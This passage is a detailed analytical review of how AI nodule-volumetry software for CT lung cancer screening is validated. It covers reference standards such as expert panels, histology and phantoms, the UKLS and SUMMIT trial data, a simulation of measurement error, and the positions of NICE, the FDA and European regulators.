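In this example f(V) = V/1.2, so the 100 mm³ cut-off becomes 83 mm³. A single conversion factor will not always be enough. In HANSE, the gap between the tools shrank as nodules got larger, so each cut-off would need its own conversion.

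Recalibration corrects only the average difference between programs. Suppose two recalibrated programs still differ randomly, with a standard deviation of 15%. A nodule that the old program measures at 90 mm³ would then have a 23% chance of exceeding the new program's equivalent of 100 mm³.

Treating the old program as a permanent standard would preserve its mistakes. For example, new software would be marked down for including the outermost voxels of very small nodules, which the NELSON program sometimes left out. The old program is also an unstable reference for irregular nodules, because its volumes for them often change with the reader. Keeping it as the standard would also give one vendor an advantage, because competitors would have to imitate the program's outlines to score well.

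Rerunning the old program on today's scans would not necessarily reproduce the trial's measurements either, since volumes also depend on the scanner and reconstruction. The program itself may also change. The Italian College of Thoracic Radiology's position paper, *Low-dose CT for lung cancer screening*, warns that recall rates can differ between releases of the same software and advises centres to keep to one type and release.

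The 100 mm³ cut-off may also depend less on NELSON's software than the legacy argument implies. *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules* supported the cut-off with volumes from a different program, Veolity, with radiologists checking whether each outline was reliable. That is reassuring for Veolity, but it does not validate a package that recalls 94% of people with nodules of 50 to 150 mm³. It is also a limited test of calibration, because if cancer risk is low on both sides of 100 mm³, a modest shift in measured volume could lead to many more recalls without changing the number of cancers found.

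The NELSON software is therefore most useful as a temporary way to work out which cut-off on a new product corresponds to 100 mm³ in the trial. It is a poor guide to a nodule's true boundary. Soo and colleagues, as quoted by AuntMinnie, want shared sets of nodules for formally benchmarking all volumetry software.

Even a constant difference between programs distorts growth measurements if a centre changes programs between scans. If the new program's volumes are 29% larger, as the Siemens prototype's were for nodules of at least 34 mm³, an unchanged nodule would appear to have a doubling time of 245 days after a 90-day interval, just short enough for referral under ESTI's three-month cut-off of 250 days. Remeasuring the earlier scan with the new program avoids the problem.

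### Evidence for products on the European market

Medical software needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets European law, before a company can sell it in the EU. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) identified 16 CE-marked products for analysing lung nodules. Fourteen measured both solid and pure ground-glass nodules, and 12 also assessed growth. Only two were confirmed to measure nodules next to the pleura, where software often makes large errors.

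Six of the 16 products had no peer-reviewed evidence. The other ten had 60 studies between them, 42 of which examined diagnostic accuracy. Only 13 examined technical or potential clinical performance, a category that includes reproducibility and agreement between programs. The review groups its totals by type of evidence, not by task, so at most ten products have published evidence about measurement.

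Of the 60 studies, 27 were by vendor-independent researchers, 24 used scans from lung cancer screening, 15 included scanners from more than one manufacturer, and 4 tested the AI prospectively. Antonissen and colleagues left out tests of prototypes and studies without human data, such as phantom studies. Their search ended on 1 January 2025, before the comparison of three products on routine scans and the study by Tokur and colleagues.

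Germany already requires computer-assisted detection and volumetry for every screening scan. Kicky van Leeuwen, a co-author of the review, points out in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* that every participating centre therefore has to choose a product, with little guidance on how much evidence is enough or how to test the software locally. She contrasts this with Dutch plans for AI in breast cancer screening, where central validation comes before purchase but means a slower start.

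## Cancer diagnosis as the reference

Screening exists to find cancer, so some researchers check whether the AI flagged the people who turned out to have it, rather than comparing its measurements with those of expert panels or other programs. A pathologist's diagnosis does not depend on anyone's outline of the nodule, so an AI system cannot score well just because similar software produced the reference. But size is only a rough guide to cancer, so an AI system can measure a nodule correctly and still be counted as missing a cancer.

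### How researchers establish who had cancer

The strongest evidence is histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Doctors rarely do the biopsy or operation needed to get tissue when a nodule looks harmless, so researchers have to rely on follow-up for most participants.

*Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules* describes how nodules were classified as cancer or benign in an analysis of 11,355 people from SUMMIT, a London screening study. The cancer diagnoses came from hospitals and the national cancer registry. Where a patient declined a biopsy or doctors thought one inappropriate, a specialist team decided without histology. The researchers counted a nodule as benign if it disappeared, stayed stable for two years or proved harmless on investigation. For participants who missed the two-year visit, they assumed a nodule was benign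 if the registries held no lung cancer diagnosis three years after the first scan.

They also matched each cancer to a nodule by its location in the lung. Without this step, software can be credited with catching a cancer when it flagged a different nodule. For example, if a participant has a harmless 200 mm³ nodule in the left lung and a 60 mm³ cancer in the right, software that flags only the left nodule has flagged a person with cancer without flagging the cancer for follow-up.

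| Solid nodule on the first SUMMIT scan | Participants | Later cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,809 | 37 (0.8%) |
| Under 100 mm³ | 4,183 | 34 (0.8%) |
| 100 to under 300 mm³ | 1,235 | 42 (3.4%) |
| 300 mm³ and over | 511 | 152 (29.7%) |

Risk rises steeply with size, but 34 of the 228 cancers in people with solid nodules (15%) started below 100 mm³. With a 100 mm³ cut-off, software that reproduced every SUMMIT volume exactly would have a sensitivity for cancer of only 85%, because the cut-off itself would exclude those 34 cancers.

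In the UKLS trial, too, larger nodules were more often cancer. *Volume and location of screen-detected lung nodules associated with lung cancer* (2026) reports two years of follow-up on 373 solid and part-solid nodules of at least 100 mm³, of which 34 (9.1%) proved to be cancer. The published risk ratio implies that about 31 of these were among the 140 nodules of 300 mm³ or more, and about three were among the 233 smaller ones.

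### The same AI against two references

In *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scored AVIEW LCS against both kinds of reference, using first-round scans from 1,252 UKLS participants. A European expert panel, which did not see the individual readings, called 815 scans negative and 437 indeterminate or positive. The researchers then compared the AI's results with the 31 histologically confirmed lung cancers from the first round.

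The AI's negative predictive value (NPV) was 92.0% against the panel and 99.8% against histology. In their study of perifissural nodules on the same scans, Jiang and colleagues report that the AI found nodules of at least 100 mm³ in 431 people, which leaves 821 negative. If that count applies here, about 66 of the 821 were negative misclassifications by the panel's standard. The other figures marked "about" in the table are based on the same count.

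| | Against the expert panel | Against histology |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scans in the reference | 437 of 1,252 (35%) | 31 of 1,252 (2.5%) |
| AI's NPV | 92.0% | 99.8% |
| NPV of calling every scan negative | 65.1% | 97.5% |
| Reference positives that the AI called negative | about 66 of 437 (15%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| Reference negatives that the AI flagged | about 60 of 815 (7%) | about 401 of 1,221 (33%) |

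At most one of the roughly 66 scans that the AI misclassified as negative contained a first-round cancer. If the panel's reads had been the only reference, all of these scans would have counted as the same kind of error.

The false-alarm rate, by contrast, rises from about 7% to 33%, although the AI's 431 positive results are the same in both columns. This does not count against the AI in particular, because at least 406 of the panel's own 437 positives also had no first-round cancer. The 100 mm³ cut-off selects people for another scan, and most of them will turn out to be healthy.

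### What the 99.8% refers to

The 99.8% is the share of the AI's negative scans for which histology did not confirm a first-round cancer. One cancer among 821 negatives would give 99.9%, so the published figure may rest on a slightly different count. The share is high partly because cancer is rare. Calling every scan negative would have given 97.5%.

It is more useful to compare the AI's result with chance. A random selection of 821 scans would have included about 20 of the 31 cancers, but the AI's negative group contained one. This is good evidence that the AI separated high-risk scans from low-risk ones, and it is easier to interpret than a difference between 97.5% and 99.8%.

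Murphy, in the news report *AI reduces CT lung cancer screening workload by nearly 80%*, gives 99.8% as the result against the reference standard, but the correct figure is 92.0%. Murphy also writes that the AI can do the job with "100% accuracy". The vendor Coreline Soft's web page on *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study* calls the 99.8% a sensitivity. That is impossible with 31 cancers, because finding all of them gives 100% and finding 30 gives 96.8%.

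Which of those two applies depends on what "found" means. The AI marked the nodule in all 31 cases but classified one case as negative because the nodule measured under 100 mm³. University of Liverpool's *AI successfully reduces workload in lung cancer screening* nevertheless states that the AI flagged every confirmed cancer for further review, and Healthcare in Europe's *AI shows potential for workload reduction in lung cancer screening* repeats this. If the AI were a first reader that removed negative scans from the radiologists' list, its sensitivity would be 30 out of 31, because nobody would review the scan with the misclassified cancer and the participant would wait for the next regular scan.

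A radiologist who applied the same cut-off to the same volume would also have called the scan negative, but one who looked at the scan might have noticed a suspicious shape and overridden the cut-off.

The estimated workload reduction of up to 79% needs a similar check. If the AI had called 79% of the 1,252 scans (989) negative, an NPV of 92.0% would mean that the panel agreed on about 910 of them. The panel called only 815 scans negative, so the 79% must include something besides the AI's negative results on these scans. With the count of 821, the AI would have removed 66% of the scans from the list.

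### Growth at follow-up

*AI performance for nodule volume doubling time* (2026) repeated the double comparison on 939 follow-up scans (361 at three months and 578 at twelve) from 710 UKLS participants. A scan was positive if the largest nodule had both a solid component of at least 100 mm³ and a doubling time of 400 days or less.

At three months, the panel called 11 scans positive. The AI missed one of them (9.1%). *AI Performance for Lung Nodule Growth in UK Lung Cancer Screening* (Davies, 2025) reports three human readers, who missed between two and seven (18.2% to 63.6%). The AI also called 28 scans positive that the panel did not, or 7.8% of the 361, so ten of its 38 positive results at three months matched the panel's.

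At twelve months, the AI had five positive misclassifications among 578 scans (0.9%). The rate should fall over a longer interval, because measurement error matters less. But the two groups of scans may also have contained different mixes of nodules, so the interval may not explain the whole improvement.

Doctors diagnosed nine cancers in this group. The panel had called four of them positive, and the AI measured a doubling time of 400 days or less in all four at the three-month scan. The human readers missed or delayed one to three of these four referrals. The panel had called the other five cancers negative, mainly because they measured under 100 mm³, and the AI measured fast growth in three of them.

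### Were the three extra cancers AI errors?

The volumes that the AI measured determine whether those three results counted as errors against the panel. The study's abstract gives only the doubling times, so there are two possibilities.

| AI's volume for the three nodules | AI's result under the study's rule | Scored against the panel | Scored against diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 mm³ | Negative | Three correct negatives | Three missed cancers; 4 of 9 found |
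| 100 mm³ or more | Positive | Three false alarms | Three cancers found; 7 of 9 found |

Either way, using cancer diagnosis as the reference instead of the panel's reading reverses the result for these three cancers. If the AI agreed with the panel that the nodules were small, it was correct by the panel's standard but missed three cancers. If it measured them as larger, up to three of its 33 positive misclassifications were cancers that the panel had missed.

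The first row looks more likely. The abstract states that the AI "identified VDT ≤ 400 days" in these cancers, not that it classified them as positive. Davies describes the AI as a safety net for small cancers that volume-based rules would leave out, which also suggests the AI's volumes were below the cut-off.

If so, the figure of seven cancers out of nine belongs to a different rule, which refers anyone with a fast-growing nodule of any size. The misclassification rates of 7.8% and 0.9% do not apply to it. This rule would produce more false alarms, because small nodules are numerous and their growth is hard to measure. In SUMMIT, 71% of participants with a solid nodule had none larger than 100 mm³, apart from any whose cancer was not in their largest nodule.

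A rough calculation from the SUMMIT figures gives about eight cancers among 1,000 people with nodules under 100 mm³. A similarly rough estimate from the repeat scans by Gietema and colleagues is fewer than ten false alarms per 1,000 unchanged nodules at three months if the software outlines the nodules completely, but about 170 if it does not. Whether a rule based on growth alone is workable could therefore depend on how well the software outlines the nodules.

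The three results are still evidence that the AI measured real growth. Even if one in six unchanged nodules appeared to grow that fast, the chance of at least three out of five doing so would be only about 4%.

### Nine cancers

Four out of four sounds decisive, but so few cases cannot establish a high detection rate. If the AI's true rate is p, the probability of detecting all four cancers is p⁴. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that probability falls to 2.5%:

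p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.40

An AI system that detects only 40% of such cancers would detect all four in a sample of four about once in 40 attempts. The other UKLS results have wide intervals too.

| Result | Observed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI measured fast growth in cancers that the panel called positive | 4 of 4 (100%) | 40% to 100% |
| AI measured fast growth in any of the follow-up cancers | 7 of 9 (78%) | 40% to 97% |
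| Panel called the follow-up cancer positive | 4 of 9 (44%) | 14% to 79% |
| AI missed a panel positive at three months | 1 of 11 (9%) | 0.2% to 41% |
| AI flagged a first-round cancer at baseline | 30 of 31 (97%) | 83% to 99.9% |

The AI and the panel assessed the same nine cancers, so a paired test is appropriate. The AI measured fast growth in three cancers that the panel called negative, and it measured fast growth in every cancer that the panel called positive. The difference is not statistically significant (exact test, p = 0.25). On the four panel-positive cancers, the AI also does not differ significantly from any of the human readers, even the one who missed or delayed three of them.

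The panel comparison at three months has slightly more cases. The worst reader missed seven of 11 positives and the AI missed one. The p-value is 0.03 if that reader also missed the scan the AI missed, and 0.07 if not. The difference between the AI and the reader who missed two is not statistically significant.

A study would need 36 cancers, with none missed, to put the lower limit for sensitivity at 90%. At the UKLS rate of nine cancers per 710 people in follow-up, it would need about 2,800 people. The nine follow-up cancers cannot safely be added to the 31 from baseline, because some may be counted in both. The baseline study included cancers found at the three-month scan, according to the figure caption that Healthcare in Europe reproduces.

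### Catching cancers by measuring too large

When a cancer reference counts only missed cancers, software scores better if it overestimates nodule size, and the SUMMIT data show by how much. If software overestimates every nodule's volume by 25%, an 80 mm³ nodule reaches the 100 mm³ cut-off, so the software flags the same people as accurate software with an 80 mm³ cut-off.

| | Accurate volumes | Volumes 25% too large |
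|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 228 | 194 (85.1%) | 198 (86.8%) |
| People without cancer flagged, out of 5,701 | 1,552 (27.2%) | 1,975 (34.6%) |

The inaccurate software finds four more cancers, so it would look better in a study that reported only sensitivity. It also flags 423 more people without cancer, about 106 for each extra cancer. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* describes the same trade-off when radiologists use AI: they tend to place nodules in higher risk categories, so they find more cancers but also send more healthy people for surveillance scans.

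In the UKLS baseline study, the AI flagged 431 people and the expert panel flagged 437. The totals could be this close even if the AI measured some nodules too large and others too small, because its roughly 60 positive and 66 negative misclassifications nearly cancel out. The AI and the panel could also both have overestimated nodule size. *Volume and location of screen-detected lung nodules associated with lung cancer* reports that the trial's own semi-automated measurements put solid or part-solid nodules of at least 100 mm³ in only 279 people. Different nodule outlines could explain the gap, but that count also excludes calcified nodules, and the panel and the AI may have found nodules that the trial's readers did not report.

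Growth results are even less likely to reveal errors in measured size, because a constant percentage error cancels out of the doubling time. Software with such an error could identify every fast-growing cancer in a trial and still put many people's nodules on the wrong side of a size cut-off.

### People who never had a biopsy

Histology exists only for people whom doctors investigated, and in UKLS the trial's readings led to those investigations. The AI analysed the scans later, so its results could not lead to a biopsy. If it identified a cancer that the trial's doctors had dismissed, that result would count as a false positive unless the cancer came to light some other way. If the AI and the doctors both dismissed a cancer, the AI's result would count as a true negative.

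Follow-up finds some of these cancers but can miss slow-growing ones for years. A 60 mm³ cancer with a doubling time of 400 days would reach about 400 mm³, or 9 mm across, after three years. At that size it would probably cause no symptoms. Without another scan, the patient would not appear in a cancer registry, and a study that relied on the registry would record the nodule as benign.

In the University of Liverpool release, Matthijs Oudkerk, co-lead author on the baseline study, says that UKLS has more than five years of follow-up. This makes an undiagnosed cancer less likely. But the AI's score is based on the 31 cancers from the baseline round, so a cancer found in year four would not necessarily change it.

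Undiagnosed cancers would lower the AI's sensitivity much more than its NPV. If three of its 821 negative scans contained an undiagnosed cancer, the NPV would fall from 99.9% to 99.5%, but sensitivity would fall from 97% to 88%, because the AI would have flagged 30 of 34 cancers.

Longer follow-up introduces a different error, because some of the cancers it finds did not exist at the time of the scan and software could not have detected them. In SUMMIT, 37 people with no reported nodule were diagnosed with lung cancer during follow-up. Researchers can separate new cancers from overlooked ones by rechecking the first scan. SUMMIT researchers did this and measured nodules that the original reader had not reported but that later proved malignant. They did not do the same for benign nodules, which is reasonable for estimating cancer risk but would give an incomplete list for testing detection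 software.

### The size of the removed nodule

A pathologist can measure a nodule directly after a surgeon removes it, but the lung has collapsed by then, so the measurement may not match the nodule's size in the body. A solid nodule contains little air and changes less than the lung around it, while a ground-glass nodule is partly filled with air and can shrink considerably and lose its visible edge.

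Formalin, the usual preservative, shrinks tissue further. If it shortened every dimension by 10%, the volume would fall by 27%, since 0.9³ = 0.73. Software that measured the nodule's volume correctly in the patient would then appear to overestimate it by 37%. A correction for average shrinkage would help only if all specimens shrank by about the same amount.

The pathology measurement is also coarse. Pathologists usually record diameters, often to the nearest millimetre, rather than volumes. A spherical nodule recorded as 10 mm could be 9.5 to 10.5 mm wide, with a volume of 449 to 606 mm³. If the pathologist cuts the specimen at a different angle from the CT slices, the longest diameter on the cut surface may not match the one on the scan. For some cancers, the size used for staging is that of the invasive part alone, which may be much smaller than the whole nodule.

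Tumor growth before surgery adds an error in the other direction. A cancer that doubles in volume every 100 days grows by 23% in the 30 days between a scan and an operation. This growth could largely offset the specimen's shrinkage, so a close match between the CT and specimen volumes would be partly luck.

Surgeons also remove few of the nodules for which accurate measurement matters most. In SUMMIT, 152 of the 228 malignant nodules measured at least 300 mm³ and only 34 measured under 100 mm³. Specimens from such a programme would therefore include few nodules near the lower cut-off and hardly any benign ones.

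A specimen can still reveal a large measurement error. If software measured a nodule at 500 mm³ and the pathologist found a solid sphere 6 mm across, shrinkage could explain the difference only if every dimension had shrunk by 39%. A far more likely explanation would be that the software had included a blood vessel in its outline.

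## Simulations and evidence reviews: what measurement error does to decisions

In a computer simulation, unlike a study of patients, researchers know the true size of every nodule and which ones are cancer, because they set both. They can then add measurement errors and count how many people get the wrong follow-up.

### A million simulated nodules

Patel, Auguste and colleagues (2024), based mainly at the University of Warwick, simulated a million people in *Translating potential improvement in the precision and accuracy of lung nodule measurements*, each with one important nodule 3 to 30 mm wide. They took the nodule sizes and types from a Korean screening project, so 93.9% of the nodules were solid. The chance of cancer rose with size, as in the NELSON trial, and 22,516 nodules were malignant. These grew over time, while the benign ones stayed the same size.

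Four simulated readers, each with a different typical error, then measured every nodule's diameter and rounded it to the nearest millimetre. A fifth reader used the true sizes.

| Simulated reader | Average error | Standard deviation | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 0 | 0 | Set by the simulation |
| Consensus of radiologists | 0 | 0.1 mm | Assumption |
| AI alone | +0.234 mm | 0.771 mm | Test on patients' nodules |
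| Radiologist with AI | +0.182 mm | 0.639 mm | Same test, with one error corrected |
| Manual measurement | −0.770 mm | 0.959 mm | Phantom study for the average, assumption for the standard deviation |

The people were managed for up to four years under a simplified version of the BTS guidelines. Solid nodules under 5 mm needed no follow-up, those from 5 to under 6 mm were scanned again after a year, and larger ones were scanned again after three months. A doubling time of 400 days or less at any scan led to referral for biopsy or treatment. Solid cancers of 8 mm or more had a 91.8% chance of referral straight after the first scan, compared with 17.1% for benign nodules of that size. Subsolid nodules of 5 mm or more stayed under surveillance for four years unless they grew by more than 2 mm between scans.

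### Perfect measurement found the fewest cancers

| Simulated reader | Cancers referred | Benign nodules discharged | Average surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 59.9% | 98.0% | 4.2 months |
| Consensus of radiologists | 60.8% | 97.5% | 4.7 months |
| AI alone | 62.9% | 95.2% | 5.4 months |
| Radiologist with AI | 62.5% | 95.8% | 5.1 months |
| Manual measurement | 61.4% | 95.4% | 4.0 months |

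Applying the guidelines to the true nodule sizes led to the fewest referrals of people with cancer, but also the fewest unnecessary referrals. AI alone found 691 more cancers but referred 26,751 more people with benign nodules, about 39 for each extra cancer.

Measurement error can help detect cancers that the guidelines would otherwise exclude from follow-up. Even with perfect measurement, 27.9% of the cancers were excluded after the first scan, mostly because they were under 5 mm. If software measures a 4.7 mm cancer as 5.2 mm, the person stays in follow-up and the cancer may be found. Rounding 4.6 mm up to 5 mm has the same effect. This probably explains most of why the consensus reader's measurements gave slightly better results than the true sizes.

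Random error also creates false growth. A solid cancer with a doubling time of 700 days should lead to discharge after a year, but an error on either scan can make it look fast-growing. The effect is clearest in subsolid nodules. Manual measurement had the largest errors, yet it detected 32.3% of subsolid cancers, nearly twice the 16.8% detected using the true sizes. It also led to wrong referrals for 8.7% of benign subsolid nodules, compared with none using the true sizes.

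A programme can detect more small cancers by lowering its cut-off and accepting more follow-up, so a higher detection rate does not prove that its measurements are better.

The same caution applies to tests with real readers. In the study by Park and colleagues, software raised the radiologists' average sensitivity for cancer from 85.2% to 91.6% and lowered their specificity from 81.9% to 76.3%. Either better detection or larger measurements could produce that result.

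### AI assistance against manual measurement

AI assistance found 249 more cancers than manual measurement and wrongly referred 3,866 fewer people. It also led to earlier referrals, with 901 more cancers referred after the first scan, although the difference fell to 333 after the three-month scan.

AI assistance also led to more surveillance of people with benign nodules. After the first scan, 30.5% of them needed another, compared with 23.4% with manual measurement. That is about 69,000 more people, or 277 for each extra cancer eventually found.

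The paper's figures for manual measurement are inconsistent. It gives the share of benign nodules discharged as 93.4% for solid nodules, 91.3% for subsolid nodules and 95.4% for both combined, but a combined rate cannot be higher than both of the separate rates. If the separate figures are right, the combined rate is about 93.3%, and the advantage of AI assistance is about 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.4.

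### Errors taken from different references

The comparison also depends on where the readers' errors came from. The simulation was part of a health technology assessment, a review of evidence and costs for health services. In *Software with artificial intelligence-derived algorithms for detecting and analysing lung nodules*, Geppert, Auguste and colleagues (2025) explain how the team chose the simulation's inputs.

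The data on the AI's errors came from a test of the program Veye Chest on 80 nodules at a Dutch teaching hospital. An experienced radiologist and a resident agreed on the reference diameters, and a third radiologist settled disagreements. The AI matched the reference to the millimetre for 54 nodules, measured 19 as larger and four as smaller, and failed to measure three. Across the 77 measured nodules, the AI's diameters were on average 0.234 mm larger than the reference.

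The manual reader's average error came from *Sensitivity and accuracy of volumetry of pulmonary nodules* (2013), in which two observers measured plastic spheres of known size in a Lungman phantom. They underestimated the diameters of solid spheres by 10.1% on average, or 0.77 mm for the average sphere diameter of 7.6 mm.

The simulation therefore used AI errors measured against radiologists' readings and radiologist errors measured against known sizes. To combine them, it assumed that a consensus of radiologists has no bias. But if one radiologist measuring by hand underestimates a nodule by 0.77 mm, a panel measuring by hand should make much the same error. The panel would then measure a true 8 mm nodule as about 7.2 mm, and the AI would measure it as about 7.5 mm, whereas the AI's average measurement in the simulation is 8.2 mm.

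On this reading, the AI underestimates nodules too, and the average gap between AI alone and manual measurement is about 0.2 mm instead of 1.0 mm. The phantom study offers some support, since its older semi-automated software, which did not use AI, also underestimated the diameter of solid spheres, by 3.7%. Using both errors from that study would have given a gap of about 0.5 mm on a 7.6 mm sphere.

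Geppert and colleagues could also have taken the manual error from a study that compared CT measurements with tumours after surgery, where manual diameters were 2.38 mm too large. The team preferred the phantom result because other studies had found software diameters to be similar to manual ones or larger. Shrinkage of the removed tumours may also explain part of the 2.38 mm. When the team tested alternative sources, manual measurement found more cancers than AI and discharged fewer benign nodules, so the ranking on both outcomes depended on which study supplied the error.

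### How much the readers vary

The team modelled the AI-assisted reader by taking the results for AI alone and assuming that a radiologist would correct the single 4 mm error, which occurred because the software included an artery in the measurement. They did not observe radiologists using AI. Correcting that one nodule reduced the standard deviation from 0.771 to 0.639 mm and prevented 5,609 unnecessary referrals in the simulated population.

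One nodule had so much influence because the simulation drew its errors from a normal distribution, which turns a rare large mistake into slightly larger errors on every nodule. With these simulated errors, the AI would match the panel to the millimetre for about 46% of nodules, compared with 70% of those it measured in the Dutch test. The team also ran a version that adjusted the spread of the errors to match the observed agreement.

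In the phantom data, manual measurement had a standard deviation of 0.52 mm, smaller than that of either AI reader. Patel and colleagues expected manual measurement to vary more than AI-assisted measurement, so they replaced this figure with 1.5 times the AI-assisted standard deviation. But they also cite a limit of 1.73 mm for differences between readers, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.62 mm for one reader, almost the same as with AI. The simulation can show what would follow if AI made measurements more consistent, but it is not evidence that AI does so.

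In another test, the researchers removed every reader's average error and kept the variation. The AI readers then reached the right decision sooner without discharging fewer benign nodules in the long run. That advantage depends on the assumed difference in variation, which limits what can be learned from the test.

The simulation probably exaggerates false growth as well. It appears to draw a new error at every scan, since benign nodules could not otherwise seem to grow. But software that includes an artery in a nodule's measurement on one scan may include it again on the next, and the two errors would largely cancel. For the AI-assisted reader, two measurements of an unchanged nodule can differ by about 1.8 mm before rounding. By comparison, the 15% volume change that Bartlett and colleagues proposed as a growth threshold corresponds to a diameter change of only 0.3 mm on a 6 mm nodule.

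Rounding makes the problem worse. If a nodule measures 6 mm and then 7 mm after 90 days, its calculated doubling time is 135 days. A 1 mm increase at three months is enough for referral even if the nodule first measured 18 mm. Patel and colleagues used diameters because volume can also be measured without AI, but this means their findings on growth apply poorly to software that measures volume directly.

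### The evidence behind the review

Geppert and colleagues rated all 27 studies in the health technology assessment at high risk of bias. Twenty-four used existing scans. Readers generally agreed with each other at least as well with AI as without it, but Geppert and colleagues called the effect on measurement accuracy "unclear". The same group judged the quality of the evidence similarly in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, which searched for screening studies up to March 2023.

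Only three of the 27 studies compared diameters with a reference standard, and only one of those also checked volumes.

| Software | Nodules | Reference for diameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearRead CT | 100 subsolid | Two chest radiologists, with a third for disagreements | Software smaller on average (12 mm against 14 mm) |
| Veye Chest | 80 of all types | A radiologist and a resident, with a third reader for disagreements | Software larger in 19 of 23 size disagreements |
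| ClearRead CT, used only to remove vessels from the image | 65 solid | Average of the same two readers' measurements on ordinary images | Close agreement |

The conflicting results for ClearRead CT and Veye Chest may be due to the nodules as much as the software, because the edge of a subsolid nodule is partly a matter of judgement. In the vessel-removal study, two readers measured the nodules with a conventional program, and the average of their own measurements served as the reference for both diameter and volume, so the study did not test AI measurement.

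That reference makes errors look small. On ordinary images, the readers' average volume errors were +3.7% and −2.7%. If two readers measure a nodule as 103 and 97 mm³, each is only 3% off their average of 100 mm³, even if the nodule's true volume is 130 mm³.

The evidence on agreement is stronger. When seven readers assessed 160 screening scans, using Veolity reduced the number of Lung-RADS category disagreements caused by differences in diameter from 207 to 68. In another comparison, two radiologists measured the solid part of 102 subsolid nodules. Their limits of agreement were −5.1 to +2.8 mm by hand and ±2.1 mm with the software. Part of this agreement may come from the readers sharing the same nodule outlines.

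Other studies compared software with radiologists without determining which was right. AI-Rad Companion measured 233 nodules as 19.7% wider on average than an expert radiologist did, which for a sphere means about 70% more volume.

The review reports that Veye Chest's volumes differed from individual radiologists' by an average of 1.38 mm³, almost the same as the 1.39 mm³ between radiologists. These figures are geometric means and are almost certainly ratios, because differences in mm³ this small look implausible for nodules of 3 to 30 mm that radiologists had outlined by hand. If so, the software and a radiologist typically differed by 38%, about as much as two radiologists did, and agreement was not very close in either case. This fits the average Dice score of 0.83 between radiologists, which allows one mask to have up to 41% more volume than the other.

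Accuracy figures also leave out nodules that the software could not outline. According to Patel and colleagues, the review found that outlining failed or the reader rejected the result in up to 57% of nodules, depending on the study. In the one study that gave rates by type, failures were more common for pure ground-glass nodules (34%) than for solid ones (7%).

The review found no study that tested whether software correctly detects growing nodules. Its literature search ended in January 2022, before the UKLS growth analysis and the HANSE comparison of two AI tools.

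### What NICE asked for

Geppert and colleagues prepared the assessment for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. Their cost model used the simulation to estimate how measurement affects follow-up. In the model, AI-assisted reading for screening cost slightly less than unaided reading and gave slightly better results. NICE's *Committee discussion* calls the model exploratory and its results only indicative, because the team had to combine data from different products into one hypothetical program.

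NICE said in its July 2023 guidance that there was not enough evidence to recommend the software. NICE's *Recommendations* allow screening centres to use it alongside a clinician's review if they also collect more evidence. For people scanned because of symptoms or for unrelated reasons, NICE limits the software to research. NICE had not changed this position by mid-2026, when its *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived computer-aided detection (CAD) software* (2023) still carried the original publication date.

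In its *Recommendations for further research*, NICE calls for studies of how accurately clinicians detect nodules, measure them and assess their growth with and without the software. Studies should ideally test more than one product and report results per person, because the follow-up of someone with several nodules usually depends on the largest one. NICE also wants data on clinical decisions and reading time.

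NICE does not specify a reference standard for measurement. The committee suggested that centres could audit their results before and after introducing the software, or that researchers could run a randomised trial. Either could show whether the software leads to more repeat scans or more cancer diagnoses. But the simulation shows that both numbers can rise because the software overestimates nodule size, so a study of measurement accuracy would need a separate reference standard.

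### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted expert readers as the reference for measurement software. Innolitics' *qCT LN Quant* summarises the evidence for a program that the FDA had cleared by October 2024, when Healio (2024) published an interview about it. The company compared the program's measurements of 216 solid nodules from 104 people with those of three expert radiologists, which the summary calls "ground truth".

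The median absolute error was 20.7% for volume, 11.1% for the long diameter and 14.3% for the short diameter. A 20.7% overestimate of volume is only a 6.5% overestimate of effective diameter, so by that measure the program and the experts agreed better on volume than on either diameter.

Half of the nodules had a volume error larger than 20.7%. An error of that size could put any nodule between about 83 and 126 mm³ on the wrong side of the European 100 mm³ cut-off. Some of the error may come from the experts, and this median does not show how large the worst errors were.

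According to Innolitics, the FDA summary mentions "predefined success criteria" but gives no explicit limits, so it is hard to tell what result would have been unacceptable. Innolitics also notes that the clearance document for another product, InferRead Lung CT.AI, does not state whether the reference for detection was expert consensus, pathology or patient outcomes. *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that qCT Lung, which detects nodules and measures their diameter and volume, has also been cleared, but gives no accuracy figures.

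Hahn, May and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung* that European approval lets manufacturers choose their own test data. They cite a German court's view that a CE mark does not guarantee quality. Assessors check the performance the manufacturer claims, which may not be what a screening programme needs.

### A shared test with several references

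Hahn and colleagues propose an independent test set for Germany, with different references for different tasks. They would check volume measurements with physical phantoms and simulated nodules. They want several radiologists to independently outline the nodules on patients' scans, so that testers can see how much the reference varies. Repeat examinations would show how consistently software measures change.

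The simulated nodules are digital shapes of known volume that researchers insert into real screening scans that had no suspicious findings. Hahn and colleagues show six examples in scans from the HANSE trial, including a solid nodule of 55 mm³, one attached to the pleura and a faint ground-glass nodule of 411 mm³. This method combines a known volume with real lung tissue, which a plastic phantom cannot do. But the researchers must decide how the edge of each nodule blurs into the lung, and software that treats edges in the same way may have an advantage.

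For detection, they consider radiologists' marks insufficient because readers differ on which findings need follow-up. They want to add a large set of cases in which tissue diagnosis or follow-up has established whether the person had cancer. Software would first run alone, which makes products easier to compare, and then with radiologists correcting its results, as they would in practice.

As with LUCQUE, manufacturers would not see the test scans. Hahn and colleagues also cite FDA advice to choose test cases at random from a larger collection, limit how often each case is used and record every access. They want the collection updated as new scanners and reconstruction methods appear, and suggest that public funding and manufacturers' fees could pay for it. They name volume accuracy as one of the main results to report, but do not propose a maximum acceptable error.
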